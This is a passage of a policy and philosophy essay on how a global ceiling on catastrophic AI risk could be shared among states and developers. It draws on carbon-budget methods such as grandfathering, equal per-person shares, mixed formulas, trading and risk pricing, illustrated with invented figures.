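Knight defends moderate grandfathering on different grounds, arguing that each extra permit should go to whoever would benefit most from it. Suppose one person emits 6 tonnes and another, equally well off, emits 3, and their combined emissions must fall to 5. If each has received permits for 2 tonnes, 1 tonne is left. Without it, the high emitter must cut emissions by two-thirds and the low emitter by one-third, so the high emitter would probably benefit more from it. Knight applies this reasoning only after everyone's basic needs have been met, and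 adds that high emitters can often make cheap emissions cuts that low emitters have already made.

That qualification matters more for AI. A high emitter usually depends on the energy its emissions come from, whereas a high-risk developer may just have skipped tests that others paid for. A larger share would benefit such a developer mainly by letting it keep skipping them.

### The only deal on offer

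A more practical defence of grandfathering is that the largest users would refuse any other deal. An agreement that lets them keep much of their advantage may be better for everyone than no agreement. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of the rule's use in environmental policy, finds that it can sometimes be the only workable mechanism.

Knight accepts that states may take such a deal, but compares it to paying protection money, which may be sensible without making the demand legitimate. Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, acknowledge that some people support grandfathering for purely pragmatic reasons, but call it "morally perverse" to treat it as a principle of fairness. They point out that the word comes from laws passed after the American Civil War to undermine equal voting rights, and that in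 both cases an unjust distribution was used to justify its own continuation.

Dooley and colleagues also object to studies that average grandfathering with principles that protect the poor. They argue that guaranteeing a decent minimum contradicts guaranteeing existing advantages, so there is no sensible compromise between the two. Knight's version partly avoids this problem because it meets basic needs first and gives weight to past use only in dividing what is left, if the total is large enough to leave anything.

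The practical argument has force for AI, since either the United States or China could defeat a global ceiling by staying out. However, it justifies giving them only the share needed to bring them in, which need not be proportional to past activity. For example, COSPAR gave both superpowers equal shares. Even grandfathered shares might not bring today's leaders in, since they would still require very deep cuts.

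### What would count as past activity in AI

Carbon negotiators agree on what to measure, but negotiators dividing a limit on AI risk would have to choose a measure. They could use computing capacity, the number of frontier models, revenue or the risk that each party has already imposed on the world. Their choice would largely determine who gets the biggest share.

Computing capacity is the easiest of these to check, because large data centres are hard to hide. But shares based on it would favour the United States, which has far more of it than China, so China would be unlikely to accept them.

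Much of this gap comes from chips. China's Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia, and the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. A rule based on computing capacity would therefore give the United States a larger share partly because it had limited China's purchases. The parties would also have to decide whose capacity a data centre counts as, since it may be in one country, belong to a company from another and run models for a developer from a third.

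China would get a larger share if shares were based on the number of frontier models, because several of its companies build large general-purpose systems. But developers could easily inflate the count by releasing one system under several names. Revenue is easier to audit, but revenue-based shares would be small for developers that let anyone download their models for free, even though those developers can't withdraw the copies if a model turns out to be dangerous.

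Suppose states X and Y have two developers each. Developer A owns the most data centres, B has the most customers, C releases many free models, and D is small and careless. In the invented figures below, a different developer ranks first on each base.

| Base for the shares | A (state X) | B (state X) | C (state Y) | D (state Y) | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 80% | 20% |
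| Revenue | 30% | 55% | 10% | 5% | 85% | 15% |
| Number of frontier models | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Risk already imposed | 15% | 10% | 15% | 60% | 25% | 75% |

State X gets 80 percent or more under two of these rules and 40 percent or less under the other two. Developer D gets 12 times as much under a rule based on past risk as under one based on computing capacity. Each party would presumably argue for the rule that gives it the largest share, and the definition of grandfathering doesn't specify which rule is right.

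### Rewarding the most reckless

Past risk is the worst base for dividing the budget, though it looks like the most natural one because the budget limits risk and past risk corresponds to past emissions in climate policy.

Suppose two developers build equally capable systems that would each create a risk of 10 percentage points without safeguards. One spends heavily on safety and reduces its risk to 2 points, while the other does nothing. If a 1 percent ceiling is divided in proportion to past risk, the careless developer receives 0.83 points and the careful one 0.17. The careful developer would have received 0.5 points if it had also done nothing, so its safety work reduces its share by two-thirds.

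Both developers then have to cut their risk by about 92 percent, but the careless one can start with the easy measures that its rival has already taken. Caney's complaint that grandfathering rewards people for causing the problem is therefore stronger here than it is for carbon. A country with high emissions may have produced goods that people elsewhere wanted, but the careless developer in this example produced nothing that the careful one didn't.

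The rule would also distort estimates of risk. A developer would want its past systems to look very dangerous before regulators set the shares, and its new systems to look very safe afterwards. Regulators could guard against this by using the same method to assess past and new systems, but no existing method is reliable enough to settle disputes over the estimates.

### The base year

Any form of grandfathering needs a date or period for measuring past activity. Knight points out that a single year is arbitrary. A cold country might have an unusually warm winter in the base year, burn little fuel, and receive a quota too small for ordinary winters. A single year would be even less representative for AI, because a developer that finished its largest training run in December could look far more active than one that finished in January. An average over several years would reduce this problem.

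A future base year is much more dangerous. Nash (2010) explains that people who expect a government to hand out rights according to use may increase their use to get more rights. Suppose states announce that shares will follow computing capacity at the end of 2028, and that five developers start with equal amounts. If one developer doubles its capacity and the others don't, its share rises from 20 to 33 percent. If it doesn't and the other four do, its share falls to 11 percent. Each developer therefore has a reason to build, whatever it expects the others to do. If all five double, each still gets 20 percent, but the world has twice as much computing power for frontier AI, and the developers have probably hurried to install it.

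Basing shares on past risk would make the effect worse, because developers could win a larger share by releasing more dangerous systems before the deadline. Even without such a rush, they would have a reason to delay safety improvements. The 2019 review finds that grandfathering removes users' incentive to cut back before regulation arrives, because early cuts shrink their later allocation. States could correct for this by estimating what each developer's activity would have been without the early cuts, but that estimate would also be disputed.

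Nash describes the usual remedy of measuring activity from before the limits. If shares are based on 2025, developers can't increase theirs by building more data centres later. But AI changes so quickly that the figures would soon be out of date. A developer with 5 percent of the world's capacity in 2025 and 30 percent when the agreement was signed would have to make far deeper cuts than its rivals. It would probably refuse to join unless the parties chose a later year, while developers whose share had fallen would insist on 2025.

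If the parties promised to update the base period at each renewal of the agreement, developers would rush to build before each one. To prevent that, states would have to choose a past period once and keep to it, even as the shares reflected the current industry less and less.

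## Equal shares per person

Unlike grandfathering, a rule of equal shares per person ignores what anyone has done so far and divides the budget among states in proportion to their populations. Officials would need no record of past risk, and a developer could not enlarge its country's share by building faster or taking less care. The rule would move most of the budget from the United States and China, which lead in AI, to states that have no frontier developer.

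### Equal claims to the atmosphere

The carbon version of the argument dates from 1991, when Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi published *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. They were responding to the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation that had calculated each country's responsibility for warming. Oceans and forests absorb part of what people emit, and the institute had credited countries with this absorption in proportion to their emissions. Agarwal and Narain thought the absorption belonged equally to everyone, so they credited it in proportion to population.

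Suppose two countries with equal populations emit 90 and 10 tonnes, and nature absorbs 50. Under the institute's method, they are left with 45 and 5 tonnes, so the first bears 90 percent of the blame. If each country gets half of the absorption instead, the first is left with 65 tonnes and the second has more credit than it needs, so the first bears all of the blame. With real figures, changing the method cut China's share of responsibility from 6.4 to 0.57 percent and raised that of developed countries from 52.6 to 67 percent, according to India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*. More accurate data on deforestation raised the developed countries' share further, to 78.5 percent.

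The philosopher Peter Singer made a similar case in *One World* (2002), comparing the atmosphere to a sink into which everyone pours waste. People need a rule for dividing the remaining capacity only once the sink can't take everyone's waste, and then nobody has an obvious claim to more than anyone else. Singer therefore took equal shares as the starting point. He thought this was lenient towards rich countries, because it made no deduction for the waste they had already poured in.

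### The German budget approach

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a panel of nine scientists that advises the German government, turned this idea into national figures. In WBGU's *Solving the climate dilemma*, written for the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, the council proposed a single formula:

national budget = global budget × national population ÷ world population.

The global budget was 750 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels between 2010 and 2050, which gave a two in three chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Each person alive in 2010 would get about 110 tonnes, or 2.7 tonnes a year. Germans were then emitting 11 tonnes a year each and Americans 19.

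| | Share of world population, 2010 | Budget for 2010–2050 (billion tonnes) | Emissions in 2008 (billion tonnes) | Years until the budget runs out at the 2008 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.2% | 9.0 | 0.91 | 10 |
| United States | 4.6% | 35 | 6.1 | 6 |
| China | 20% | 148 | 6.2 | 24 |
| India | 18% | 133 | 1.5 | 88 |
| World | 100% | 750 | 30 | 25 |

China and the United States emitted almost the same amount, but China's budget was four times as large. If the United States had cut its emissions in a straight line from 2010, it would have had to reach zero in 11 years to stay within its budget. The council thought no rich country could stay within its budget by domestic cuts alone, and expected rich countries to buy allowances from poorer ones.

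WBGU also calculated a stricter version that started the count in 1990, when the first report of the UN's climate panel had informed every government of the problem. Under that version, the United States had already exceeded its budget through 2050 by 56 billion tonnes, and Germany by about 1 billion. The council called such countries "carbon-bankrupt" and judged the plan too politically difficult to carry out. Its recommended version started the count in 2010 and lowered the required chance of staying below 2°C from 75 to 67 percent, which raised the amount available after 2010 from 600 to 750 billion tonnes. The council accepted more danger for everyone partly to make the division easier to agree on. Negotiators over AI risk would also be tempted to raise the limit, since a larger budget makes every share easier to accept.

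Governments and researchers still use equal shares per person for carbon and have extended the method to other resources. In *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water*, a report for the Swiss environment office, Kulionis, Froemelt and Pfister (2021) included it among five rules for calculating Switzerland's share of global limits. They distinguish greenhouse gases, which do the same damage wherever people emit them, from water use, which mainly affects the local river basin. A global AI catastrophe resembles greenhouse gases in this respect, because it would reach people however far they lived from the developer.

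### The formula applied to AI

A ceiling of 1 percent, divided among about 8.2 billion people, gives each person

0.01 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹²,

or a little over one chance in a trillion of causing a global catastrophe. In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk Contracts*, the post's author suggested a much smaller allowance of 10⁻¹⁵ for each person alive in 2016. The table uses rounded current populations for both figures.

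| | Population | Share of the budget | Permitted risk under a 1% ceiling | Permitted risk at 10⁻¹⁵ per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | 17.8% | 0.18% | 1 in 680,000 |
| China | 1.42 billion | 17.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 700,000 |
| United States | 0.35 billion | 4.3% | 0.043% | 1 in 2.9 million |
| World | 8.2 billion | 100% | 1% | 1 in 120,000 |

The smaller allowance implies a ceiling about 1,200 times stricter than 1 percent. The post's example of 5 × 10⁻¹² per person would permit a total risk of about 4 percent if everyone had that allowance. A change in the allowance that looks small therefore moves the world's total from negligible to alarming. Negotiators would be safer agreeing on the total first and then dividing it, as WBGU did.

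Even under a 1 percent ceiling, a developer that posed a 0.2 percent risk would need the allowances of 1.6 billion people, more than live in any country. The American share would cover only about a fifth of that risk.

The rule also requires different cuts from the two leading powers. Suppose American developers create 16 percentage points of risk and Chinese developers create 4. Grandfathering under a 1 percent ceiling would require both countries to cut their risk by 95 percent. Equal shares per person would require a cut of 99.7 percent from the United States and 95.7 percent from China. The United States would be left with 0.043 percentage points instead of 0.8, and it could reasonably doubt that any frontier developer could operate within that limit.

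### Whether people have equal claims to impose risk

Agarwal, Narain and Singer were dividing something useful that people can safely consume up to a point. McLaughlin (2024) observes in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* that most philosophers who write about climate justice make the same assumption. They start from a limit on warming that rules out any threat to human survival, then ask how to share the remaining emissions. An AI risk budget has no such safe portion, so an argument for equal shares has to show that people have equal claims to endanger one another. Three legal and moral philosophers, none writing about AI, developed ideas that might support that claim.

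One way to test their arguments is to apply them to a farmer in Malawi who would suffer in an AI catastrophe like anyone else but will never build an AI system.

In *An Anatomy of Values* (1970), Charles Fried assumed that nobody can pursue ordinary purposes without sometimes putting others at risk. He also assumed that people who live together all contribute to a common pool of risk by accepting some danger from one another. He concluded that each of them may draw on the pool to put others at risk, if the purpose is serious enough to justify the risk.

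The farmer contributes to Fried's pool but takes out nothing for AI. The farmer does draw on it in other ways, for instance by driving a truck to market, but far less than an AI developer does. If the farmer has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone on the road, that causes an average of 0.0001 deaths over ten years. A developer with a 0.2 percent chance of killing a million people causes 2,000 deaths on average, or 20 million times as many. If the pool is for everyone's benefit, it would have to limit how much any one person or company can take.

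Fried also argued in the book that society should spend its lifesaving budget to save the most lives. LaRue (1972), in *A Comment on Fried, Summers, and the Value of Life*, objected that rescue and prevention each serve several values, so they do not form a single budget. In LaRue's example, the commander of a patrol expects 1.8 deaths if the patrol abandons a wounded soldier and 3.3 if it attempts a rescue. The commander might still attempt it out of loyalty, and because soldiers who expect their comrades to come back for them may fight better. An AI risk budget has a similar weakness, since it counts a risk taken to develop a vaccine the same as an equal risk taken to sell advertising. Fried's condition about serious purposes would distinguish between the two, which equal shares alone would not do.

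George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) gives a more exact account of fairness between people who endanger each other. Fletcher was trying to explain when courts should make one person pay for another's injury.

1. Everyone has a right to as much security from harm as is compatible with the same security for everyone else.
2. When people impose about the same risk on each other, as ordinary drivers do, their security stays equal.
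3. When one person imposes a much greater or different kind of risk than the other imposes in return, the second loses some of that equal security.
4. The second person is therefore entitled to compensation if the risk leads to injury.

Two aircraft flying near each other put each other at risk of a collision. They also endanger the people in the houses below, who do nothing to endanger the pilots. Frontier developers likewise impose both kinds of risk. Each could suffer from a catastrophe that another causes, but so could a farmer who does nothing to endanger them.

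Fletcher allowed excuses, as when a court excused a cab driver who endangered pedestrians by jumping from a moving cab to escape a gunman. A developer would have a weaker excuse if it pleaded that a rival's progress forced it to hurry, because it chooses to stay in the race, whereas the driver faced sudden personal danger. Developers also could not easily plead ignorance, the other main excuse, when their own safety policies describe the catastrophes they might cause.

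Equal shares per person would satisfy Fletcher's principle if all 8.2 billion people used their allowance of 1.2 × 10⁻¹², because each would then impose on the others the same risk that each of them imposed in return. But reciprocity depends on the risks people actually create, and a farmer who never uses the allowance creates none. If five companies use up the whole budget, the farmer faces the same one-sided danger whether the rule gave those companies their shares directly or through billions of other people.

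Fletcher's remedy would not help the farmer either. He thought society may need some activities that impose one-sided risks, so he would allow those and let victims claim damages afterwards. But human extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid, and the damages from a disaster that killed millions could easily exceed what a company is worth. The farmer's equal right to security would have to be protected in advance, by limiting the risk itself or by providing benefits before any disaster.

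In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) rejects Fletcher's principle altogether. He finds no convincing moral reason why one-sidedness should matter in itself, and argues that two other considerations outweigh it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. The developer can avoid the risk by not building the system, while the farmer can do nothing to avoid a global catastrophe. The benefits are harder to judge. If AI gives the farmer better medicine or crops, the farmer has a weaker complaint than someone who gets only the danger.

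Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk by others, unless something overrides it. In his view, an equitable system of risk-taking can override the right, but only if it benefits the individual exposed. A large benefit to humanity as a whole would therefore not be enough to justify the risk to the farmer, who would have to gain as well.

The gain needed to offset the farmer's risk depends heavily on how the parties define a catastrophe. Suppose developers use the whole 1 percent over ten years and the farmer expects to live another 40 years. If the catastrophe is extinction, the farmer loses almost five months of life on average. If it kills a million people at random, the farmer's own chance of dying is about 1 in 820,000, and the average loss is 26 minutes. A slightly better rural clinic could make up for 26 minutes, but making up for five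 months would take far more. Neither estimate includes what the farmer's children might lose.

Hansson's condition suits AI best of the three because it applies to people who bear a risk without creating any. However, it gives only limited support to equal shares. A system that gave two countries the entire budget could satisfy the condition if everyone else gained enough, while equal shares could fail it if the farmer's government used the farmer's allowance or passed it on and the farmer got nothing in return.

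### Equality in one good

The philosopher Simon Caney objects to treating emissions separately from everything else that people need. On this view, a fair division of one good depends on who has the others. Someone with little money, poor land and no hospital may deserve more than an equal share of emissions to make up for what they lack, while someone rich enough to buy clean energy may need less.

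WBGU partly accepted the point. It called equal shares a "first approximation" and said that a country's wealth and ability to cut emissions should also affect its obligations. A defender can add that no treaty on carbon or AI could settle how everything in the world should be distributed. Equal shares at least give negotiators a simple starting point and require any state that wants more to explain why.

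Caney's objection applies differently to AI because benefits can reach countries that have no share of the risk budget. A family without electricity usually needs someone to generate power nearby, which may cause local emissions until clean sources are available. But a clinic in Malawi can use a model built in California. Giving Malawi a larger share of the risk budget would do little for the clinic, while guaranteeing the clinic affordable access to the model might help a great deal. If the aim is to help people who have less, negotiators should consider access to AI before the right to create risk.

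### States without frontier developers

Most states have no frontier AI developers to use their share. The United States and China together have about 22 percent of the world's population, so under equal shares their developers could use about 0.22 percentage points of a 1 percent risk budget. The other 0.78 points would belong to states with little or no frontier AI development.

One reply is that an unused share benefits everyone, including its owner. If those states left their shares unused, the total risk would be about 0.22 percent, less than a quarter of the agreed ceiling. They could instead sell them, and the money would compensate their people for the danger. A state might also save its share for a future industry, as WBGU's formula allowed India to do with emissions. Without equal shares, a country that started late would have to ask the existing powers for a share.

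COSPAR's reserve for other nations served this purpose, but it was only 12 percent of the permitted risk. In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union had about 12 percent of the world's people, so equal shares per person would have roughly reversed the split. Both governments would probably have refused, even though much less was at stake than in AI.

If states could not transfer their shares, developers would have a reason to move to populous countries. India would have about four times as much permitted risk as the United States, and a company that moved there might get most of it because it would have no Indian rivals at the frontier. A country of 10 million people would be entitled to a risk of only 0.0012 percent, less than a hundredth of what a developer with a 0.2 percent risk would need. The host government would decide how much danger a company could create for everyone else,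 so a populous state with weak regulators could attract the developers that stricter states had turned away.

### Which population to count

Populations change, so the parties would have to choose which year's figures to use. By WBGU's figures, China had 22 percent of the world's people in 1990 and 20 percent in 2010, while India went from 16 to 18 percent. India has since overtaken China. Under a 1 percent ceiling, 1990 populations would give China 0.22 percentage points and India 0.16, whereas current populations would give each between 0.17 and 0.18.

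A later year favours countries whose populations are growing quickly. WBGU preferred a fixed year, partly so that governments would have no reason to encourage population growth to gain a larger budget. Singer suggested using United Nations projections for a future date, which would allow for expected growth without rewarding a country for exceeding it. Either approach is workable, and the choice of year matters much less here than it does for grandfathering, because a population rarely changes by more than a few percent in a year, while a developer might double its computing capacity.

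The choice is harder for a budget that never renews, because people who are not yet born will also bear the risk. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for a century and everyone alive today or born in that time had an equal claim, around 21 billion people would share the budget, and each person's allowance would fall to about 4.7 × 10⁻¹³. People alive today would together be entitled to about 39 percent of the budget, so they would take more than twice their share if they used the whole 1 percent.

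### Who would hold the shares

The argument for equal shares starts from individual people, but states would hold the allowances. WBGU accepted this for carbon, taking the view that the principle of equality gives governments a fair basis for dividing a total but does not give individuals an enforceable right to equal emissions. This is practical because governments can make treaties and regulate companies, and 8.2 billion people cannot negotiate separately.

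A government that holds its people's emissions shares will usually use some of them to supply those people with power and transport, but it could use their AI risk shares to build surveillance systems or weapons they never wanted. An Indian citizen who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous would have contributed 1.2 × 10⁻¹² to the national share and could not take it back.

States could in principle give the allowances to individuals, who would each decide whether to release theirs to a developer. The budget would then work partly as a vote on how much risk to take. If nine people in ten refused, developers could use only 0.1 percentage points of the 1 percent. This scheme would respect the original argument better than national shares do, but nobody has a way to run it worldwide, and people living under a harsh government could hardly refuse freely. A more modest safeguard would require a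 national parliament to approve each large use of its country's share.

### Permission is not consent

Even an equal division would expose people to a danger they had not accepted. Some readers of Fletcher think that drivers cannot complain about the ordinary risks of driving because they impose the same risks on others. The farmer has imposed no comparable risk through AI, and having an unused allowance is not the same as agreeing that others may use theirs.

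Requiring everyone's actual consent would go too far, because a single refusal could stop almost any activity. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, points out that an unlimited right against risk would drastically restrict what people may do, since ordinary actions constantly create some danger for others. He proposes instead that people have a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason, and also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk.

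He then separates two kinds of risk. People may impose the first kind without justifying each risk, because a general ban would restrict their freedom too much. Anyone who imposes a risk of the second kind needs a sufficient reason, because a general permission would do too much damage to other people's well-being. Riding a bicycle through a town plausibly belongs to the first kind, while building a system that might kill millions belongs to the second, if anything does.

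On Steigleder's account, an equal share could therefore limit the risk a state may allow, but it could not justify imposing that risk. If the United States gave a developer its entire 0.043 percentage points, the developer would still need a reason for exposing the farmer to each part of that risk, and it could not give as its reason that the farmer has the same allowance as every American.

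## Mixed formulas, trading and offsets

Most states would get almost nothing if shares of the risk limit were based only on past activity, but dividing it by population alone would leave the United States too little for a frontier developer to operate. Climate negotiators faced a similar deadlock, and researchers responded with formulas that combine the two principles. Governments also let countries and companies trade their emission allowances, or earn extra ones through offsets, by cutting emissions elsewhere. Mixed formulas would carry over to AI fairly well. Trading is riskier because a buyer may be less careful than the seller, and offsets could reward developers for creating danger.

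### Weighing present use against population

The simplest mixed formula for carbon comes from Raupach, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*. Applied to any limited total, it reads

share = (1 − w) × share of current use + w × share of world population.

The weight *w* runs from 0 (grandfathering) to 1 (equal per-capita shares). The shares always add up to 100 percent.

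Suppose state A has 4 percent of the world's people and 75 percent of the computing capacity used for frontier AI. State B has 17 percent of the people and 15 percent of the capacity. All other states together have 79 percent of the people and 10 percent of the capacity.

| | A | B | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 (computing only) | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| w = 0.5 | 39.5% | 16% | 44.5% |
| w = 1 (population only) | 4% | 17% | 79% |

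State B has little reason to care about *w*, because its computing capacity per person is close to the world average. China was in much the same position on carbon, since Raupach and colleagues found that it needed steep cuts under every value of *w*. The dispute is between A and the states with little computing, so B might be able to broker a compromise.

For carbon, the practical argument for the middle value, *w* = 0.5, is strong. Moving from *w* = 0 to *w* = 0.5 raised North America's required annual rate of emissions cuts by about 30 percent but lowered Africa's by about 70 percent. At *w* = 1, North America would have had to cut its emissions by more than 15 percent a year.

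The compromise would be harder on A in the case of AI. If total risk is 20 percent, divided in proportion to computing, and the ceiling is 1 percent, A has to reduce its risk from 15 percentage points to 0.75 under grandfathering and to 0.395 at *w* = 0.5. The required cut rises only from 95 to 97.4 percent, but A's developers would be allowed about half as much risk, and the last reductions are probably the hardest.

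The formula does not determine *w*, and 0.5 is less neutral than it looks. If negotiators measured current use by the number of frontier models, and A had 40 percent of those, its share at *w* = 0.5 would be 22 percent instead of 39.5. Two sides that had agreed on equal weights would still have to agree on how to measure current use.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong review, discusses Plan A, a scenario in which countries agree to cap their production of robots and computing. The reviewer expects the caps to be the hardest part to negotiate, because a per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on what each country already had. The reviewer sees no obvious point on which the two countries could settle.

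### Moving towards equal shares

Contraction and convergence, which the campaigner Aubrey Meyer promoted for carbon, raises the weight *w* from 0 to 1 by an agreed date. National shares move from present use to equal shares per person over that period, while the world's total falls each year.

Suppose states allow 0.3 percentage points of risk in the first year, then 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, for a total of about 1 percent, and raise *w* in equal steps from 0 to 1. By the fifth year, A gets only 4 percent of the allowance. Over all five years, however, it gets 48.4 percent, compared with 15.8 percent for B and 35.9 percent for the others. A does better than it would with a fixed *w* of 0.5 because its share is largest when the annual allowance is largest, and it would get an even larger share if the allowance fell faster.

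States with little AI would therefore accept less now in return for a promise about later years. The EU's free carbon permits are a warning, since the EU has repeatedly moved the date for ending them. A single formula applied to the whole budget at the start would be less vulnerable to such changes. Raupach and colleagues describe their formula as a simplified version of contraction and convergence that doesn't depend on assumptions about each year's emissions.

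### Ability to pay

Some climate proposals also ask richer countries to do more because they can afford it. This approach usually measures capability by economic output, according to Vågerö, Inderberg and Zeyringer (2024), who compared seven principles of justice in a model of Europe's electricity supply. They note the criticism that it is based only on a country's present wealth, not its history.

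The principle is hard to apply to AI risk because the risk is concentrated. A creates 15 percentage points of risk, B creates 3 and the others create 2, and the total has to fall from 20 to 1. Suppose A has 30 percent of world income, B has 18 percent and the others have 52 percent. Dividing the 19-point cut by income would require 5.7 points from A, 3.4 from B and 9.9 from the others. But B and the others don't create that much risk, and even if they removed all of theirs, A would still be creating 9.3 points. A has to remove at least 14 points under any rule, because the total can't exceed 1.

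Ability to pay could still determine who pays for the safety work. But dividing the cost by income alone would charge the other states 52 percent of it, though they contributed 10 percent of the risk. The formula would need to exempt poor countries and account for who created the risk.

Delegation Risk Framework suggests a different version for AI. Organisations with advanced safety teams would get smaller risk budgets because they can do more checking, while early-stage projects would get larger ones because they need flexibility. This would allow more danger from developers who are less able to control it.

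### Dividing too little among competing claims

Each state will probably propose the formula that suits it best. Raupach and colleagues suggest that a country should ask whether the result would be acceptable if everyone else acted on similar principles. In the three-party case, A would claim 75 percent of the budget based on computing, while B would claim 17 percent and the others 79 percent based on population, for a total of 171 percent.

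Economists call this a claims problem, and the standard example is a bankrupt company that owes more than it has. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) compares the main division rules and mentions the carbon budget as an application.

- The proportional rule pays everyone the same fraction of their claim.
- Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. A party with claim cᵢ receives the smaller of cᵢ and λ, where λ is set so that the awards use up the total.
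- Constrained equal losses takes the same amount from every claim, except that nobody falls below zero.

Their own compromise guarantees each party a fixed minimum, or its whole claim if that is smaller, and divides the rest in proportion to the unmet part of each claim.

| | A (claims 75%) | B (claims 17%) | All others (claim 79%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 43.9% | 9.9% | 46.2% |
| Constrained equal awards | 41.5% | 17% | 41.5% |
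| Constrained equal losses | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| Minimum of 15%, then proportional | 41.2% | 15.9% | 42.9% |

These rules matter most to B, although *w* made little difference to it. B's share ranges from zero to its full claim depending on the rule, while A's changes by only about seven percentage points.

They also respond differently to exaggerated claims. If A claimed the entire budget, the proportional rule would raise its share from 43.9 to 51 percent, whereas constrained equal awards would still give it 41.5 percent. But constrained equal awards encourages parties to split up. If the other states formed two blocs that each claimed 39.5 percent, A and each bloc would get 27.7 percent, giving the two blocs 55.3 percent together. A would insist on treating these nearly 200 countries as one party.

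The results are more extreme if the claims are the risks each party already creates. With claims of 15, 3 and 2 percentage points on a budget of 1, the proportional rule is the same as grandfathering. Constrained equal awards gives each party a third, and constrained equal losses gives the whole budget to A. Before choosing a rule, states would have to agree on what counts as a claim, which could be as hard as agreeing on the shares.

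### The case for trading

Once the parties have their shares, trading could reduce the cost of staying within them. Suppose developers X and Y each create 0.5 percentage points of risk and each have a share of 0.3. X can remove a tenth of a point for $1 billion, while Y would have to spend $5 billion. If each makes its own cuts, X pays $2 billion and Y pays $10 billion. If Y instead buys 0.2 points from X, X cuts its risk to 0.1 and Y stays at 0.5. Their combined risk is still 0.6 points, but the safety work costs $4 billion instead of $12 billion. At a price of $3 billion per tenth of a point, each developer is $4 billion better off.

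Trading also makes the initial division less decisive. Suppose A's developers want to create 0.75 points of risk under a 1 percent ceiling. If *w* is 0, A already has enough. At 0.5 it has to buy 0.355 points from other states, and at 1 it has to buy 0.71. If a tenth of a point costs $10 billion, those purchases cost $35.5 billion and $71 billion. A's developers do the same work in all three cases, but when A has to buy, people elsewhere receive some compensation for the danger. Raupach and colleagues make a similar argument for carbon, though they leave open whether countries would make payments that large.

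Trading can increase the total risk because states can sell shares they would otherwise leave unused. If the states outside A and B needed only 0.05 of their 0.445 points, selling the rest could raise the total from about 0.6 percent to the full 1 percent. The Kyoto Protocol created a similar problem by giving some states more allowances than they needed.

### Putting a price on dangerous research

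A market would show how much developers value a share, but not how much harm the risk imposes on everyone else. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposed a way to charge for that harm in biology. It responded to experiments published in 2012 that had made a dangerous bird flu virus able to spread through the air between mammals. The US government paused funding for such work and commissioned a study, which quantified the risk of an accident but described the benefits only in words.

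They proposed converting the estimated risk into money and adding it to the cost of the research. Scientists would then judge as usual whether a project was worth its total cost. Insurers could set the price of the risk if the law made laboratories liable for any accident and required them to buy insurance. Alternatively, a public body could commission an estimate of the risk and charge the laboratory for it. This would also work for deliberate misuse, where it may be impossible to hold the laboratory liable afterwards. They warned that prices should not rise when a laboratory reports an accident, because laboratories would then stop reporting them. AI developers would also stop reporting accidents if doing so raised their prices.

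The prices become enormous for the largest risks. If a government values a life at $10 million, a 0.2 percent chance of killing a million people costs $20 billion. The same chance of killing everyone alive costs $164 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year at market prices. Farquhar and colleagues accept that even the companies that insure insurers could not cover a global pandemic, so liability might need an upper limit, with regulators responsible for anything beyond it. They add that such limits can encourage excessive risk-taking, since someone else bears the losses above the limit. Almost all the losses from a global AI catastrophe would be above it.

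A price also doesn't cap the total, because a rich enough company can pay it, and it wouldn't remove every reason to race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that compete for commercial leadership and each bear only part of the danger their speed creates. Making them pay for the rest of that danger would give them a reason to slow down, but the prize for winning would remain. In the model, the contest for leadership accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk from racing when going at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent when that chance is 25 percent.

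### Tradable limits on computing

Recent proposals for AI mostly limit computing rather than measuring risk directly. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026), a World Economic Forum article, suggests capping the computing available for high-stakes training runs and issuing permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. For example, permits for 100 units would allow a careful developer with a multiplier of 0.5 to use 200 units of computing, and a careless one with a multiplier of 2 to use 50. Inspectors would audit developers at random, and penalties would rise for repeated violations.

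Under Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2026, governments would limit the total production of robots and computing, auction permits and let them be traded freely. The revenue would fund a "Citizen's Dividend". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares the plan to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, and notes that it would be harder to evade because companies would have to buy permits before building anything. The caps are loose, however. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, production could grow fourfold each year, and the United States would have a cap of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips in 2032.

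*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) also proposes tradable allowances for AI computing, but to save energy and help smaller companies compete. It discusses allocating allowances through efficiency benchmarks, as the EU does for carbon. Such benchmarks could work against a limit on catastrophic risk. If a developer learns to build an equally dangerous model with half the computing, a fixed cap on computing allows twice as many such models, and a benchmark rewards the developer for the discovery.

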